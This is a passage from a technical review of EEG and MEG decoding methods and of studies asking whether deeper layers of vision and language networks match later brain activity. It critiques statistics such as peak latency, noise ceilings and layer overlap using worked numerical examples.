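A sustained code produces a square of high accuracy in the matrix, because a classifier trained at any moment also works at every other moment. A sequence of brief codes produces a narrow band along the diagonal. If a code returns, another patch of high accuracy appears away from the diagonal. Accuracy below chance means the signals still distinguish the stimuli, but with the opposite sign.

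In *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes*, King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) found both a diagonal and a square in MEG responses to unexpected sounds. A single deviant sound led to a series of short-lived patterns, so decoding worked from roughly 100 to 400 milliseconds, although no single classifier worked for long. An unexpected sequence of five sounds led to a pattern that lasted several hundred milliseconds.

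*Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* (2026) describes a possible return of an earlier representation. Object decoding peaked at about 120 and 200 milliseconds, and classifiers did not generalize between the peaks. But they did generalize to some extent between the first peak and 350 to 500 milliseconds. The study used Bayes factors, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, whereas an ordinary test may find no effect because it had too little data.

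*Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order* measures how quickly a code changes by comparing two durations. The first is how long a classifier trained at one time point stays above chance, on average, when tested at other time points. The second is how long decoding stays above chance on the diagonal, where each classifier is trained and tested at the same time point. If the second duration is much longer, the code is changing.

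A square is harder to interpret at the level of neurons. *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* argues that successful generalization suggests that similar neurons are active at both times, because EEG sensors record weighted sums of neural activity and the classifiers are linear. But *Testing the generalization of neural representations* warns that this mixing can make different neural patterns look alike at the sensors. So if decoding works well at both times, a failure to generalize is stronger evidence that the pattern has changed than successful generalization is that the neurons are the same.

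Reversals should also be interpreted with caution. King and Dehaene listed them as an unsolved question because several studies had reported them. According to *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, high-pass filters, which remove slow drifts, may largely cause reversals by adding a swing of the opposite sign after a response.

Accuracy can also fail to show that a classifier generalizes. If all the signals shift upwards between training and testing, the classifier may label every trial a face and score 50%, even though it still gives faces higher values than objects. King and Dehaene therefore prefer the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on how the classifier ranks the trials.

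### When does the information appear?

Researchers usually define the onset of decoding as the first moment when accuracy is reliably above chance across participants. Testing many moments produces false positives. With a sample every 5 milliseconds from 100 milliseconds before the stimulus appears to 600 after, there are 141 tests, and about 7 would be significant at the 5% level even with no signal. One solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Another is to test whether a run of neighbouring high accuracies is larger than shuffled data would produce. This test supports the run as a whole, so the run's first point is only a rough estimate of the onset of decoding.

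Analysts need to estimate the uncertainty in peak latency, and can do so with a bootstrap over participants. They find when the average curve peaks in each resampled group, and the middle 95% of these latencies is a 95% confidence interval. To compare two conditions, they calculate the difference between the conditions' peak latencies in each resampled group.

Even if the statistics are sound, the time when decoding first becomes significant may not be when the information first reaches the brain. Grootswagers and colleagues simulated three signals that all began at 50 milliseconds and peaked at 100 milliseconds but differed in strength. After they added noise, the weakest signal became significantly decodable much later than the strongest. An earlier onset for faces than for tools might therefore mean only that faces produce stronger signals. One remedy is to use less data for the stronger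 condition until the decoding peaks are equally high.

Filtering can make decoding appear to start too early. Low-pass filters smooth out fast fluctuations, and many smooth in both directions, which spreads later activity to earlier time points. In another simulation by Grootswagers and colleagues, a signal that began at 50 milliseconds became detectable 40 milliseconds too early after a 30 Hz low-pass filter. A 200 Hz cut-off had a much smaller effect. *Anticipatory attention is a stable state induced by transient control mechanisms* used a 0–6 Hz filter and found above-chance decoding before the cue appeared, which it attributes to the filter.

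Time windows create a similar ambiguity. Kaneshiro and colleagues decoded category from a 48–128 millisecond window, so category information was present by 128 milliseconds, but the classifier may have relied only on the last part of the window. The end of a window is therefore a safer estimate of onset than its beginning.

Latency can also vary from trial to trial. Suppose a response lasts 20 milliseconds and starts at 150 milliseconds on half the trials and at 190 on the others. At any moment, at least half the trials contain no response, so the decoding curve is lower and wider than the response on any single trial. In a temporal generalization matrix, the same variation widens the diagonal and can make a brief code look more sustained. A condition with more variable timing could therefore have a lower peak than another condition with the same average latency and signal strength.

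Peak times seem less sensitive than onset times to how researchers process the data. *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance* (2025) compares many combinations of processing steps in several experiments. The peaks mostly fell in similar time windows, but some combinations produced significant decoding before the stimulus began. Peak times are not very informative when accuracy stays near 100% for a long time, because the highest moment then depends on noise.

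### Sounds that unfold over time

A photograph appears all at once, but a sound keeps changing. Brain activity 400 milliseconds after a word begins may be a late response to its first syllable or an early response to its second. A temporal response function separates these possibilities by relating the brain signal to the recent history of the sound:

r(t) = Σ_τ w(τ) s(t − τ) + ε(t)

Here r(t) is the signal at one sensor, s is a feature of the sound such as its loudness, and ε is the part of the signal the model doesn't predict. The weight w(τ) is the response that follows a change in loudness after a delay τ. If a sound has bursts at 0 and 300 milliseconds and the brain responds to each 100 milliseconds later, the signal peaks at 100 and 400 milliseconds, but the weights peak only at 100.

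*Temporal Response Function-Driven Representational Similarity Analysis for Speech Perception Decoding* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combined this model with RSA. Sixteen people listened to 90 sounds of about 0.8 seconds during MEG and EEG. Human speech was only one of six sound categories, which also included animal cries and musical instruments. The researchers fitted the model's weights at every sensor for each sound, then correlated the patterns of weights for every pair of sounds at each delay. This produces one similarity table per delay without training a classifier.

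In MEG, the average correlation between sounds peaked at 0.72 at a delay of 167 milliseconds, compared with 0.64 at 160 milliseconds using the signals directly. In EEG, the peaks were at 151 and 159 milliseconds, respectively. At 128 samples per second, these timing differences are one sample, and they go in opposite directions in MEG and EEG, so they don't show that either method gives earlier peaks.

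Liu and colleagues interpret the higher correlations as greater sensitivity, but a higher average similarity doesn't mean that the patterns distinguish sounds better. A method that made every sound look identical would score 1. Both methods also gave correlations of about 0.5 before any response to the sound was possible. A stronger test would compare pairs from the same category with pairs from different categories, or train a classifier on the weights.

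### What successful decoding shows

Above-chance accuracy shows that the signals at that moment differ between the conditions in a way the classifier can use, but this may not be the difference the researchers had in mind. If participants always press the left button for animate objects, a classifier can succeed by detecting that they are preparing to move their left hand. Grootswagers and colleagues avoided this by swapping the buttons between blocks. Liu and colleagues assigned the left button to animate sounds and the right to inanimate ones, so preparing a response could have contributed to the higher similarity they found among animate sounds.

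A classifier's weights don't directly show where the information comes from either. In the earlier example with two sensors, the classifier gives sensor 1 a weight of 1 and sensor 2 a weight of −1, although sensor 2 contains no information about the picture. According to Grootswagers and colleagues, Stefan Haufe and colleagues solved this in 2014 by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data:

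A = cov(X) w

For the two sensors, this gives 26 − 25 = 1 and 25 − 25 = 0, which correctly assigns all the information to sensor 1. The result is still a map of sensors rather than brain areas.

Decoding can be at chance level even when the brain has the information. The relevant neurons may lie too deep for the sensors to detect, or their signals may cancel out before they reach the scalp.

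## Do deeper layers match later brain activity?

An analyst can compute an RDM for each moment of a brain recording and correlate each one with the RDM of a network layer. The resulting curve shows when brain activity most resembles that layer. Comparing the curves for all the layers shows whether deeper layers peak later. In most tests on trained networks they do, for both pictures and language. But there are exceptions, and a deeper layer can peak later without ever being the best match.

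### The 2016 study of objects

Later studies often take *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* as their starting point. During MEG, fifteen people viewed 118 photographs 30 times each. Each photograph showed an everyday object from a different category. The researchers trained a network with AlexNet's eight-layer design on about 900,000 other photographs of 683 kinds of object. The correct label was among the network's top five outputs for 111 of the 118 test photographs. The researchers then correlated each layer's RDM with each person's MEG RDM at every millisecond.

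All eight layers matched the MEG data significantly, with peaks between roughly 100 and 160 milliseconds. The Spearman correlation between layer number and peak latency was 0.35 (p = 0.0007). This correlation came from the second half of the network, where deeper layers clearly peaked later. Over the first four layers, the correlation was weak and negative.

Layer depth and peak time can correlate positively across all the layers even when some layers are out of order. Suppose the eight layers peak at 115, 112, 108, 105, 120, 135, 150 and 160 milliseconds. The first four are in reverse order, yet the rank correlation over all eight is 0.76. Similarly, the 2016 result supports a difference between the network's middle and its end, but not a stage-by-stage match from the first layer to the last.

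The timing differences were also small. The eight peaks spanned 60 milliseconds, so neighboring peaks were less than 9 milliseconds apart on average, and the researchers had smoothed the MEG signals with a 20-millisecond window. But they calculated the correlation of 0.35 from individual participants' data, in which peaks are noisy, so it may understate how regular the order is in the average brain response.

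### What the control networks showed

The order could come from the network's design, the task it learned, or the training process itself. To separate these explanations, the researchers built four more networks with the same design. They left the first untrained and trained the second to classify scenes, the third to classify the object photographs with shuffled labels, and the fourth to sort images of structured noise into arbitrary categories.

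| Network | Correlation between layer number and peak latency | p |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on objects | 0.35 | 0.0007 |
| Trained on scenes | 0.44 | 0.001 |
| Untrained | −0.60 | 0.0003 |
| Trained on shuffled labels | −0.01 | 0.94 |
| Trained on noise images | −0.04 | 0.68 |

The untrained network is the most informative control because its deeper layers matched earlier brain activity. Passing a picture through a chain of layers is therefore not enough to produce the usual order, in which deeper layers match later activity, and can even produce the opposite one.

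A single RDM combining all the layers of the untrained network still correlated significantly with the MEG data, and the trained network's advantage became significant only after 166 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 128 to 198). In fMRI data from the same study, the untrained network matched V1 better than the trained one did. The researchers propose that layers with random weights can act as filters for oriented edges, much like neurons in early visual areas. A good match with the first brain response is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything like human vision.

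The networks trained on shuffled labels and on noise went through as many training steps as the object network, but they performed at chance on ordinary object and scene categories. Neither showed any tendency for deeper layers to match later brain activity, and both differed significantly from the object network. So for this order to appear, training has to teach the network something useful about photographs. The researchers concluded that training specifically on real-world categories was necessary, but their evidence didn't establish this, because none of the five networks had learned from photographs without labels.

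### Scenes and their size

Two months earlier, the same group had published a related MEG study, *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016), in which 15 people viewed 48 photographs of indoor spaces. Half showed small rooms for a few people, and half showed halls for hundreds or thousands. Size was independent of clutter, contrast and brightness, and the researchers had chosen the pictures using earlier behavioural tests.

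Decoding of individual pictures peaked at 97 milliseconds. The effect of size, measured as how much more accurately pairs of different sizes were decoded than pairs of the same size, peaked at 249 milliseconds (95% confidence interval 150 to 274). In a network trained to classify scenes, the low layers showed no grouping by size, and the grouping became clearer in the high layers. Size thus emerged late in both the brain and the network. This supports the idea that deeper layers match later activity only indirectly, because the main comparison between the networks and the MEG data averaged the curves over all layers.

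Cichy and colleagues also tested whether the networks could account for the late size signal. They correlated the MEG RDMs with an RDM based on the size labels, which people had validated, and used partial correlation to remove what a network's eight layers explained. With the scene network, the correlation with size was no longer significant. With a network trained on objects, it was weaker but still significant, so the size labels explained some late activity that the object network's layers did not.

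This kind of network can capture more of the missing information, since the same design did so after training on scenes. But the signal was small. At its peak, classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate at telling apart scenes of different sizes than scenes of the same size.

### A later peak is not the same as a better match

People who say that deeper layers match later activity can mean either of two things. One is that each layer's own curve peaks later than the curve of the layer before it. The other is that the best-matching layer gets deeper as time passes. These invented correlations satisfy the first description but not the second:

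| Layer | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Late | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The layers' similarity curves peak at 100, 200 and 300 milliseconds, in order of depth. But the early layer matches brain activity best at all three times, so it is still the best choice for predicting activity at 300 milliseconds. Researchers often divide each curve by its maximum before plotting it, which makes the order of the peaks easier to see but hides which layer matches best.

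The correlation between depth and peak latency measures only the order of the peaks. It also gives layers that match brain activity weakly as much influence as those that match it strongly, although noise heavily affects when a low, flat curve peaks.

### Street scenes and eleven image models

The closest recent counterpart to the 2016 study is Tan and Deng's *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), which uses RSA with EEG. Tan and Deng reanalysed public recordings from people who viewed and rated photographs of Berlin streets. After exclusions, they had 61 participants and 55 scenes. They used the cross-validated Mahalanobis method to measure distances between the EEG responses to different scenes, and compared these with up to five layers from each of 11 image models.

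Deeper layers matched later activity in 9 of the 11 models, and the mean rank correlation between depth and latency was 0.66 (p = 0.002). The correlation was 1.00 in DINOv2 ViT-L, a vision transformer trained without labels, and 0.98 in two other models, including a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary object categories. In both versions of SigLIP, a transformer trained on pictures and their captions, the correlation was negative but not significant.

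The DINOv2 result shows that a network can develop the order without learning categories from labels. The order also doesn't seem to depend on convolution, since nine of the eleven models are vision transformers and seven of those showed it. Even the early layers of a vision transformer can use the whole image, so the order can't come only from deeper layers using larger parts of the image.

The reason SigLIP failed is less clear. Training on captions alone can't explain it, because CLIP also learns from captions, and one version of it scored 0.98. Of the eleven models, the two SigLIP models had the weakest overall match with the EEG data, at 21% and 23% of the noise ceiling's lower bound. Their curves may have been too noisy to time.

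Each model's score in this study is weak evidence on its own. If the layers peaked in random order, five layers would be perfectly ordered once in 120 cases, and four layers once in 24. The average over the 11 models is stronger evidence, but its p-value is calculated as if the models were independent. Tan and Deng compared all of them with the same recordings and scenes, so a peculiarity of those scenes could affect many of the models' scores at once.

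They also measured latency as the centre of mass of the part of the curve above half its maximum, starting at 100 milliseconds, whereas the 2016 study used the time of the highest point. The centre of mass is more stable for broad curves. But if two layers peak at 200 milliseconds and one stays high until 300 and the other until 800, the second gets a much later latency. Some of the order could therefore mean that deeper layers match the brain for longer, not that they start to match it later.

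Eye movements complicate the late part of these curves. Each scene stayed on the screen for three seconds, and participants had begun to look around by 500 milliseconds in a quarter to a half of the trials and by one second in most. Late activity may therefore reflect new views of the scene as well as further processing of the first. An equipment delay also makes the latencies about 60 milliseconds too long, but it is the same for every layer and can't change their order.

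The best model, a smaller version of DINOv2, reached only 51% of the noise ceiling. A simple description of the edges in each picture reached 36%, about as much as most of the trained models. So a network can have its layers in the right order while its geometry does not capture most of what the participants' brain responses have in common.

### Encoding models of EEG

Two other studies from 2026 applied encoding models to a much larger EEG dataset, in which ten people viewed 16,540 training pictures and 200 test pictures. Each test picture appeared 80 times, so the averaged responses had unusually little noise. However, the pictures came in rapid succession, so late responses to one picture may overlap with early responses to the next.

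Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, compared six convolutional networks with two vision transformers. They reduced each layer's features to 3,000 components, fitted a regression to predict the EEG signals, and evaluated it on the 200 test pictures. The convolutional networks predicted the signals best from their early layers, between 60 and 150 milliseconds after the picture appeared. In AlexNet, for example, the second pooling layer reached a correlation of 0.65.

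The deepest convolutional layers matched brain activity weakly throughout the recording, even in CORnet-S, whose designers had named its last stage after IT. The best-matching layer in these networks therefore did not move to the end of the network as time passed. The later blocks of the two transformers matched brain activity better, especially after 200 milliseconds.

These results don't contradict those of Tan and Deng, who found that latencies in ResNet-50 followed the order of the layers almost perfectly. A deep layer can match brain activity poorly at every moment and still reach its best match later than an early layer does.

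Baghel and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of network partly to classification training, which encourages a network to discard information that doesn't help distinguish categories. Their own controls are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because two ResNet-50s that weren't trained as classifiers, MoCo-v1 (trained without labels) and one trained on captions, declined with depth much as the classifiers did.

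The loss of information about position could be part of the reason. When the regression used every patch of the picture from a transformer, its best correlation was 0.63 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2. When it used only the single list of numbers that represents the whole picture, the best correlation was 0.45 for both. EEG responses evidently depend a good deal on where things are in the picture, and the late layers of convolutional networks have discarded much of that information. But this can't be the whole reason, because the transformers' late blocks still matched the EEG fairly strongly after 200 milliseconds even without the patches.

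Xiao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?*, tested 32 models on the same recordings, most of them vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. Layers 8 to 16 predicted the EEG signals best, between 100 and 300 milliseconds. They consider this consistent with the stages of human vision, but a single best range of layers and times doesn't show that deeper layers match later brain activity. They also divided the EEG into 100-millisecond windows, which are too coarse to detect differences like those in the 2016 study.

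Xiao and colleagues also report RSA scores, but these aren't comparable with the RSA results above. They built one RDM from the measured EEG and the other from the EEG that the regression predicted, so the scores measure the quality of the fitted predictions rather than the arrangement of pictures within the model.

### Language models and recordings inside the brain

The strongest correlations come from studies of language. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes on the brains of nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast. They gave the transcript to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, and fitted a separate encoding model for each layer, electrode and delay, with delays ranging from two seconds before a word began to two seconds after. They then averaged the results over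 the electrodes in each brain region and found the delay at which each layer best predicted the signal.

The correlation between layer number and best delay was 0.85 in the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area. It was 0.92 in the anterior part of the superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 in the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe. In the temporal pole, the first layer peaked about 100 milliseconds before the word began and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after. A layer can peak before the word because the listener may anticipate it, or because the model's activations also carry information about earlier words. These results are for words that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, but the researchers also found that later layers peaked later for words it failed to predict, and with Llama 2.

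The middle part of the superior temporal gyrus, close to early auditory cortex, did not show the order. Its correlation was −0.24, even though it had 28 electrodes, compared with 6 in the temporal pole. Encoding models using middle layers performed particularly well there, so a weak signal probably doesn't explain the result. Perhaps this region mainly processes the sound of speech, which a model trained on text doesn't represent.

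Here too, deeper layers peaked later, but middle layers predicted the signals best across delays, with a maximum at layer 22 in the inferior frontal gyrus.

Some of the p-values in this study are below one in ten trillion, but they overstate the evidence because they were calculated as if the 48 layers were independent observations. Each layer adds only a small update to the one before, so neighbouring layers tend to peak at similar times. Even a slow, random drift in peak time from layer to layer could correlate strongly with layer number.

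Two further analyses are more convincing. The effect of layer was still reliable in a statistical model that allowed for differences between electrodes and between patients. Goldstein and colleagues also created 10,000 sets of artificial layers by blending the first and last layers in varying proportions. These layers change smoothly too, but they showed a significantly weaker link between depth and the timing of brain activity than the real ones, so a gradual shift from the first layer to the last doesn't fully explain the link.

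The researchers also compared GPT-2 XL with a traditional linguistic hierarchy of speech sounds, word parts, grammar and meaning. The peaks for these four levels showed no significant order. The test was weak, because four levels would fall in perfect order by chance once in 24 cases.

### Model size and context

Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used MEG recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They fitted regressions to predict the activations of each of nine evenly spaced layers per model from the brain signals around each word, the reverse of an encoding model. They then correlated each layer's depth with the time at which the brain signals predicted it best.

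The correlation was at least 0.85 in each of the nine main models and was lowest in GPT-2 XL, the oldest. The nine include Mamba and RecurrentGemma, which carry information from word to word in a running state, so the match between layer depth and timing doesn't require a transformer. The headline figure of 0.99 comes from peak times averaged over all nine models, which removes much of the irregularity in each one. Untrained versions of the models showed no such match in timing and matched brain activity very poorly overall.

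Several trained models also failed the test. Raugel and colleagues compared eight sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text. The correlation was 0.96 for the largest, with 12 billion parameters, but 0.44 and not significant for the smallest, with 14 million. In a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the correlation was 0.93 with 1,000 words of context and 0.19 with none.

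With only nine layers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation of 0.44 for the smallest Pythia is therefore compatible with a moderate tendency for deeper layers to match later activity, or with no tendency at all. The steady increase in correlation with model size is better evidence that size matters than any single model's failure to reach significance.

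BERT, RoBERTa and the speech model wav2vec 2.0 also showed no significant order, although they matched the brain about as well overall as the other models did. All three use what comes after a word as well as what comes before it, which a listener can't do, and Raugel and colleagues suggest that this explains the lack of order. But the three models are also older and smaller than most of the others, and the Pythia results show that size alone can make a difference. A fairer test would compare models of equal size and similar training that differ only in whether they use later context.

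One explanation for the successes is that brains and language models both predict the next word. If so, the tendency of deeper layers to match later brain activity should be weaker for surprising words. The correlation was 0.83 for the least predictable quarter of words and 0.92 for the most predictable quarter, and the layers' peak times did not differ systematically between the two.

### How regular is the pattern?

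The table includes only the studies that report a correlation between depth and latency.

| Study | Method | Order found | Order absent or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* | RSA, MEG | Networks trained on objects or scenes | First four layers of the object network; networks untrained or trained on shuffled labels or noise |
| Tan and Deng | RSA, EEG | 9 of 11 image models | Both SigLIP models |
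| Goldstein and colleagues | Encoding models, intracranial recordings | Three language regions | Middle superior temporal gyrus |
| Raugel and colleagues | Regression from brain to model, MEG | All nine main language models | BERT, RoBERTa, wav2vec 2.0, the smallest Pythia, Llama 3.2 without context, untrained models |

Architecture seems to matter least to whether deeper layers match later brain activity. This order appears in convolutional networks, vision transformers, language transformers and recurrent language models. Training matters much more, since no untrained network in these studies showed the order. The training doesn't need labels, but the network has to learn something useful about its input.

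These studies support the idea that deeper layers match later brain activity reasonably well for seeing pictures and understanding words, but they give no evidence of it for hearing itself. All the positive results for speech come from models that read a transcript. The one model here that processes sound, wav2vec 2.0, did not show this order, and neither did the brain region closest to early auditory cortex.

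The sizes of the correlations can't show whether the link between layer depth and the timing of brain activity is stronger in language than in vision. The 0.35 for objects comes from individual participants' data, while the figures for language come from averages over electrodes or people, which are less noisy. The studies also timed the peaks in different ways.

RSA and regression can disagree about when the same layer matches brain activity best. Suppose brain activity distinguishes objects by shape at 100 milliseconds and by category at 200, and a layer encodes both but with far more variance for shape. Shape would dominate the layer's distances, so its RSA curve would peak early. A regression-based encoding model could weight shape and category separately, so without noise it would predict the activity perfectly at both times. In real data, the time of its peak would depend largely on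 when the recording is clearest.

In the table, the two RSA studies used pictures and the two regression studies used speech, so an apparent difference between vision and language could come from the methods. Running both analyses on the same brain recordings, with the same layers and the same definition of latency, would separate the effect of the method from any difference between vision and language.

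## Can a network without dynamics be compared with a time course?

A feedforward layer has a single fixed RDM, while a brain recording gives a new one every few milliseconds. Each brain RDM is compared with the same layer RDM, so any change in their correlation over time comes from the brain.

According to *Going in circles is the way forward* (van Bergen and Kriegeskorte, 2020), the feedforward networks used in computer vision have no meaningful dynamics, because each unit turns its input into an output instantly. Real neurons would have dynamics even in a circuit without loops, because electric charges and neurotransmitters take time to move, so the response to a still picture builds up gradually.

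Comparing depth with latency requires assuming that signals reach the brain's counterpart of layer 5 later than its counterpart of layer 4. In their 2016 study of object recognition, Cichy and colleagues acknowledged that their network doesn't model time, and relied on the strict order in which it passes information from layer to layer.

That order does not determine durations. Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, suggested 20 to 50 milliseconds per step for their own models, based on the latency of one layer of biological neurons. An eight-layer network has seven steps between its first and last peaks, so at that rate the peaks should span 140 to 350 milliseconds. In the 2016 study that measured the peaks, they spanned 60 milliseconds. But Liao and Poggio also put the delay between neighbouring cortical areas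 at about 10 milliseconds, which would give a span of 70 milliseconds. These estimates are too imprecise to test the spacing of the peaks, so researchers usually test only their order.

### Three readings of a match

Suppose brain activity best matches an early layer at 100 milliseconds and a late layer at 160. People draw at least three conclusions from such a result, and each requires different evidence.

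| Reading | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | At that moment, the brain distinguishes the stimuli by features like the layer's | A correlation that survives controls for other features and holds for new stimuli |
| Shared order | Brain and network go through the same features in the same order | A time course for each feature, corrected for changing noise and for overlap between layers |
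| Shared steps | Both compute each set of features from the one before in the same way | Interventions, or correct predictions of how activity at one moment produces activity at the next |

Even the claim that a network and the brain share features can be wrong. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2023) used a language model to predict MEG responses to words and found a peak just after each word appeared. The paper attributes this peak to the sight of the word. MEG is sensitive to sudden visual changes, and the model's activations carry information, such as how common a word is, that correlates with the number of letters. The model could therefore predict part of the visual response without any visual input.

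The claim of shared steps is much harder to establish, because two systems can pass through the same states by different operations. A calculator that squares its number twice and one that adds 2 and then 12 both go from 2 to 4 to 16. Starting from 3, however, the first goes to 9 and then 81, while the second goes to 5 and then 17. New stimuli can expose a difference between a brain and a network in the same way, but only if their operations give different results for those stimuli.

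In *Feed-forward approximations to dynamic recurrent network architectures*, Muir (2017) trained two-layer feedforward networks to map inputs directly to the stable states that small recurrent networks settle into. In one of the recurrent networks, activity spiralled in towards the stable state. The feedforward version reached nearly the same state in two steps, with errors mainly where a unit was close to switching on or off. RDMs of the final states would be almost identical, although only the recurrent network's activity spirals.

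A match between depth and latency is better evidence than a match between final states because it covers several stages, but it doesn't show how either system gets from one stage to the next. Raugel and colleagues conclude from the order of the peaks that language models and the brain have a similar "computational path". Their data can't establish this if it means that both perform the same operations.

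They also report that models that match the brain better overall have a more regular order of peaks (r = 0.54 across models and context lengths), and take this as further evidence for a shared path. But the peak of a low, flat curve is hard to locate in time, so models that match the brain weakly would tend to have less regular peaks even if they went through the same features in the same order.

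Sexton and Love did intervene on a network by replacing a layer's activity with brain activity. Their experiments tested whether the rest of the network could use the brain's signals, but not whether the brain computes its next state as the network does.

### A constructed example

An example with invented numbers shows how little is needed to produce an ordered set of peaks. Let L be an RDM based on low-level features, such as edges, and H an RDM based on high-level features, such as category. L and H are uncorrelated, and their entries have equal variance. The brain's RDM at each moment and each layer's RDM are weighted sums of L and H.

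| RDM | Weight of L | Weight of H |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 100 ms | 1 | 0.2 |
| Brain at 150 ms | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Brain at 200 ms | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Early layer | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Middle layer | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Late layer | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the brain's weights are (a, b) and the layer's are (c, d), the Pearson correlation between their RDMs is

r = (ac + bd) / √[(a² + b²)(c² + d²)]

For the early layer at 100 milliseconds, this gives 0.92/√(1.04 × 0.82), or just under 1.

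| Layer | 100 ms | 150 ms | 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Late | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

The layers peak at 100, 150 and 200 milliseconds, in order of depth, but these times don't show how either system computes its features. The brain might derive the high-level features H from the low-level features L, as a feedforward network would. It might also compute H in a separate, slower pathway, or retrieve it from memory. The order requires only that high-level features gain weight relative to low-level ones, over time in the brain and over depth in the network.

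Three peaks in a row are weaker evidence than they appear, even for a shared order, because there are only two kinds of feature here and they can come in only two orders.

### When the noise changes over time

Now add noise to the brain's RDMs, uncorrelated with L and H. Let its size be 1.5 at 100 and 200 milliseconds but only 0.2 at 150, on a scale where L and H each have a standard deviation of 1. With noise of size n, the correlation becomes

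r = (ac + bd) / √[(a² + b² + n²)(c² + d²)]

| Layer | 100 ms | 150 ms | 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Middle | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Late | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.52 |

All three layers now peak at 150 milliseconds, though only the quality of the recording has changed. An analyst who looked only at peak latencies would conclude that the layers have no order.

The remedy is to estimate a separate noise ceiling for each moment. In the example, the correlations between the true and noisy brain RDMs would be 0.56, 0.98 and 0.53 at the three moments. Dividing each column by its ceiling restores the first table of correlations. Raugel and colleagues instead divided each layer's curve by its own maximum before timing its peak. This puts the layers on a common scale but can't correct for noise that changes over time, because it divides the whole curve by a single number.

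With real data, the ceiling is an estimate, and dividing by a small, uncertain number can add more error than it removes. If the true ceiling is 0.10 and the estimate is off by 0.05 in either direction, a perfect model's corrected score could be anywhere from 0.67 to 2. It is safer to leave out moments when the ceiling is close to zero.

Another option is to compare the layers with each other at each moment. The ratio of the late layer's score to the early layer's is 0.30, 1.00 and 2.33 at the three moments, with or without the noise, because noise lowers both scores by the same factor. This ratio also becomes unstable when the scores are near zero, but it doesn't require an estimate of the ceiling.

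Changing noise can pull the peaks together, but because the ratio rises steadily, it can't on average make the late layer peak before the early one. It also can't create an order if the brain's geometry never changes, because every layer's curve would then have the same shape and peak when the signal is clearest. Something other than a changing noise level must therefore explain the reversed order in the untrained network of the 2016 study.

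All of this holds only for noise that is unrelated to the stimuli. Eye movements that differ between pictures, for instance, can add their own pattern to the brain's RDM, and that pattern may resemble one layer's RDM more than another's.

### When the layers overlap

The middle layer in the example, with weights (0.5, 0.5), is the average of the other two, with weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). It peaks at its own time and matches the brain perfectly at 150 milliseconds, but it contains nothing that the early and late layers don't. With a smooth enough recording, one could add 45 more blends and get 48 peaks in perfect order from a single gradual shift in the brain from L to H. This is why it mattered that Goldstein and colleagues compared the real layers of GPT-2 XL with artificial blends of the first and last.

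The RDMs of their network's layers correlate with each other, so Cichy and colleagues used partial correlation to isolate what each layer shares with the brain beyond what the other layers explain. They describe this check for their fMRI maps, where the match between layers and brain areas held. The same method could be used on latencies to find when the part unique to each layer best matches the brain.

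In the constructed example, such an analysis would show that the middle layer has no unique part. In real networks, neighbouring layers are often so similar that the unique parts are small and noisy. It may then be better to keep only a few layers that differ clearly, or to time the features themselves with hypothesis RDMs.

### What a fixed RDM cannot express

Suppose the brain in the example returns to its first state at 300 milliseconds, with weights of 1 and 0.2. The early layer now scores 1.00 at both 100 and 300 milliseconds. A little noise could make the second score higher, and the early layer's peak latency would then be 300 milliseconds, later than the late layer's. The full curve would show both peaks, so a fixed RDM can help an analyst detect that a feature has faded and come back. But nothing in the network corresponds to the fading or the return, because the layer computes its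 pattern only once.

Features can also move backwards through the visual system. *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics of the human visual system* (Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues, 2019) found that the distinction between animate and inanimate objects appeared in late visual areas, vanished, and then emerged in intermediate areas as it returned in the late ones. A feedforward network can't send a distinction from a late layer to an earlier one. An analyst could match an intermediate area to layer 4 at first and to layer 6 afterwards, but the change would then come from the analyst's choice of layer rather than from the network.

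A feedforward network goes through the same number of steps for every picture, so it also can't explain why some pictures take longer to recognize than others. If the brain identifies a dog in plain view 50 milliseconds before it identifies one behind a fence, the brain's RDM during those 50 milliseconds compares a finished response with an unfinished one, whereas a layer's RDM always compares responses at the same stage. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe a recurrent model by Courtney Spoerer and colleagues that keeps computing until its confidence is high enough, so it stops quickly for many pictures and runs longer for hard ones.

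### The case for treating depth as time

There is nevertheless a serious argument that the layers of some feedforward networks resemble moments in time. In a residual network, each block of layers adds an update to its input:

h_(i+1) = h_i + F_i(h_i)

Here h_i is the activation pattern that enters block i, and F_i is the update that the block computes. A simple recurrent network, in which one layer keeps feeding its output back to itself, can follow almost the same equation:

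h_(t+1) = h_t + F(h_t)

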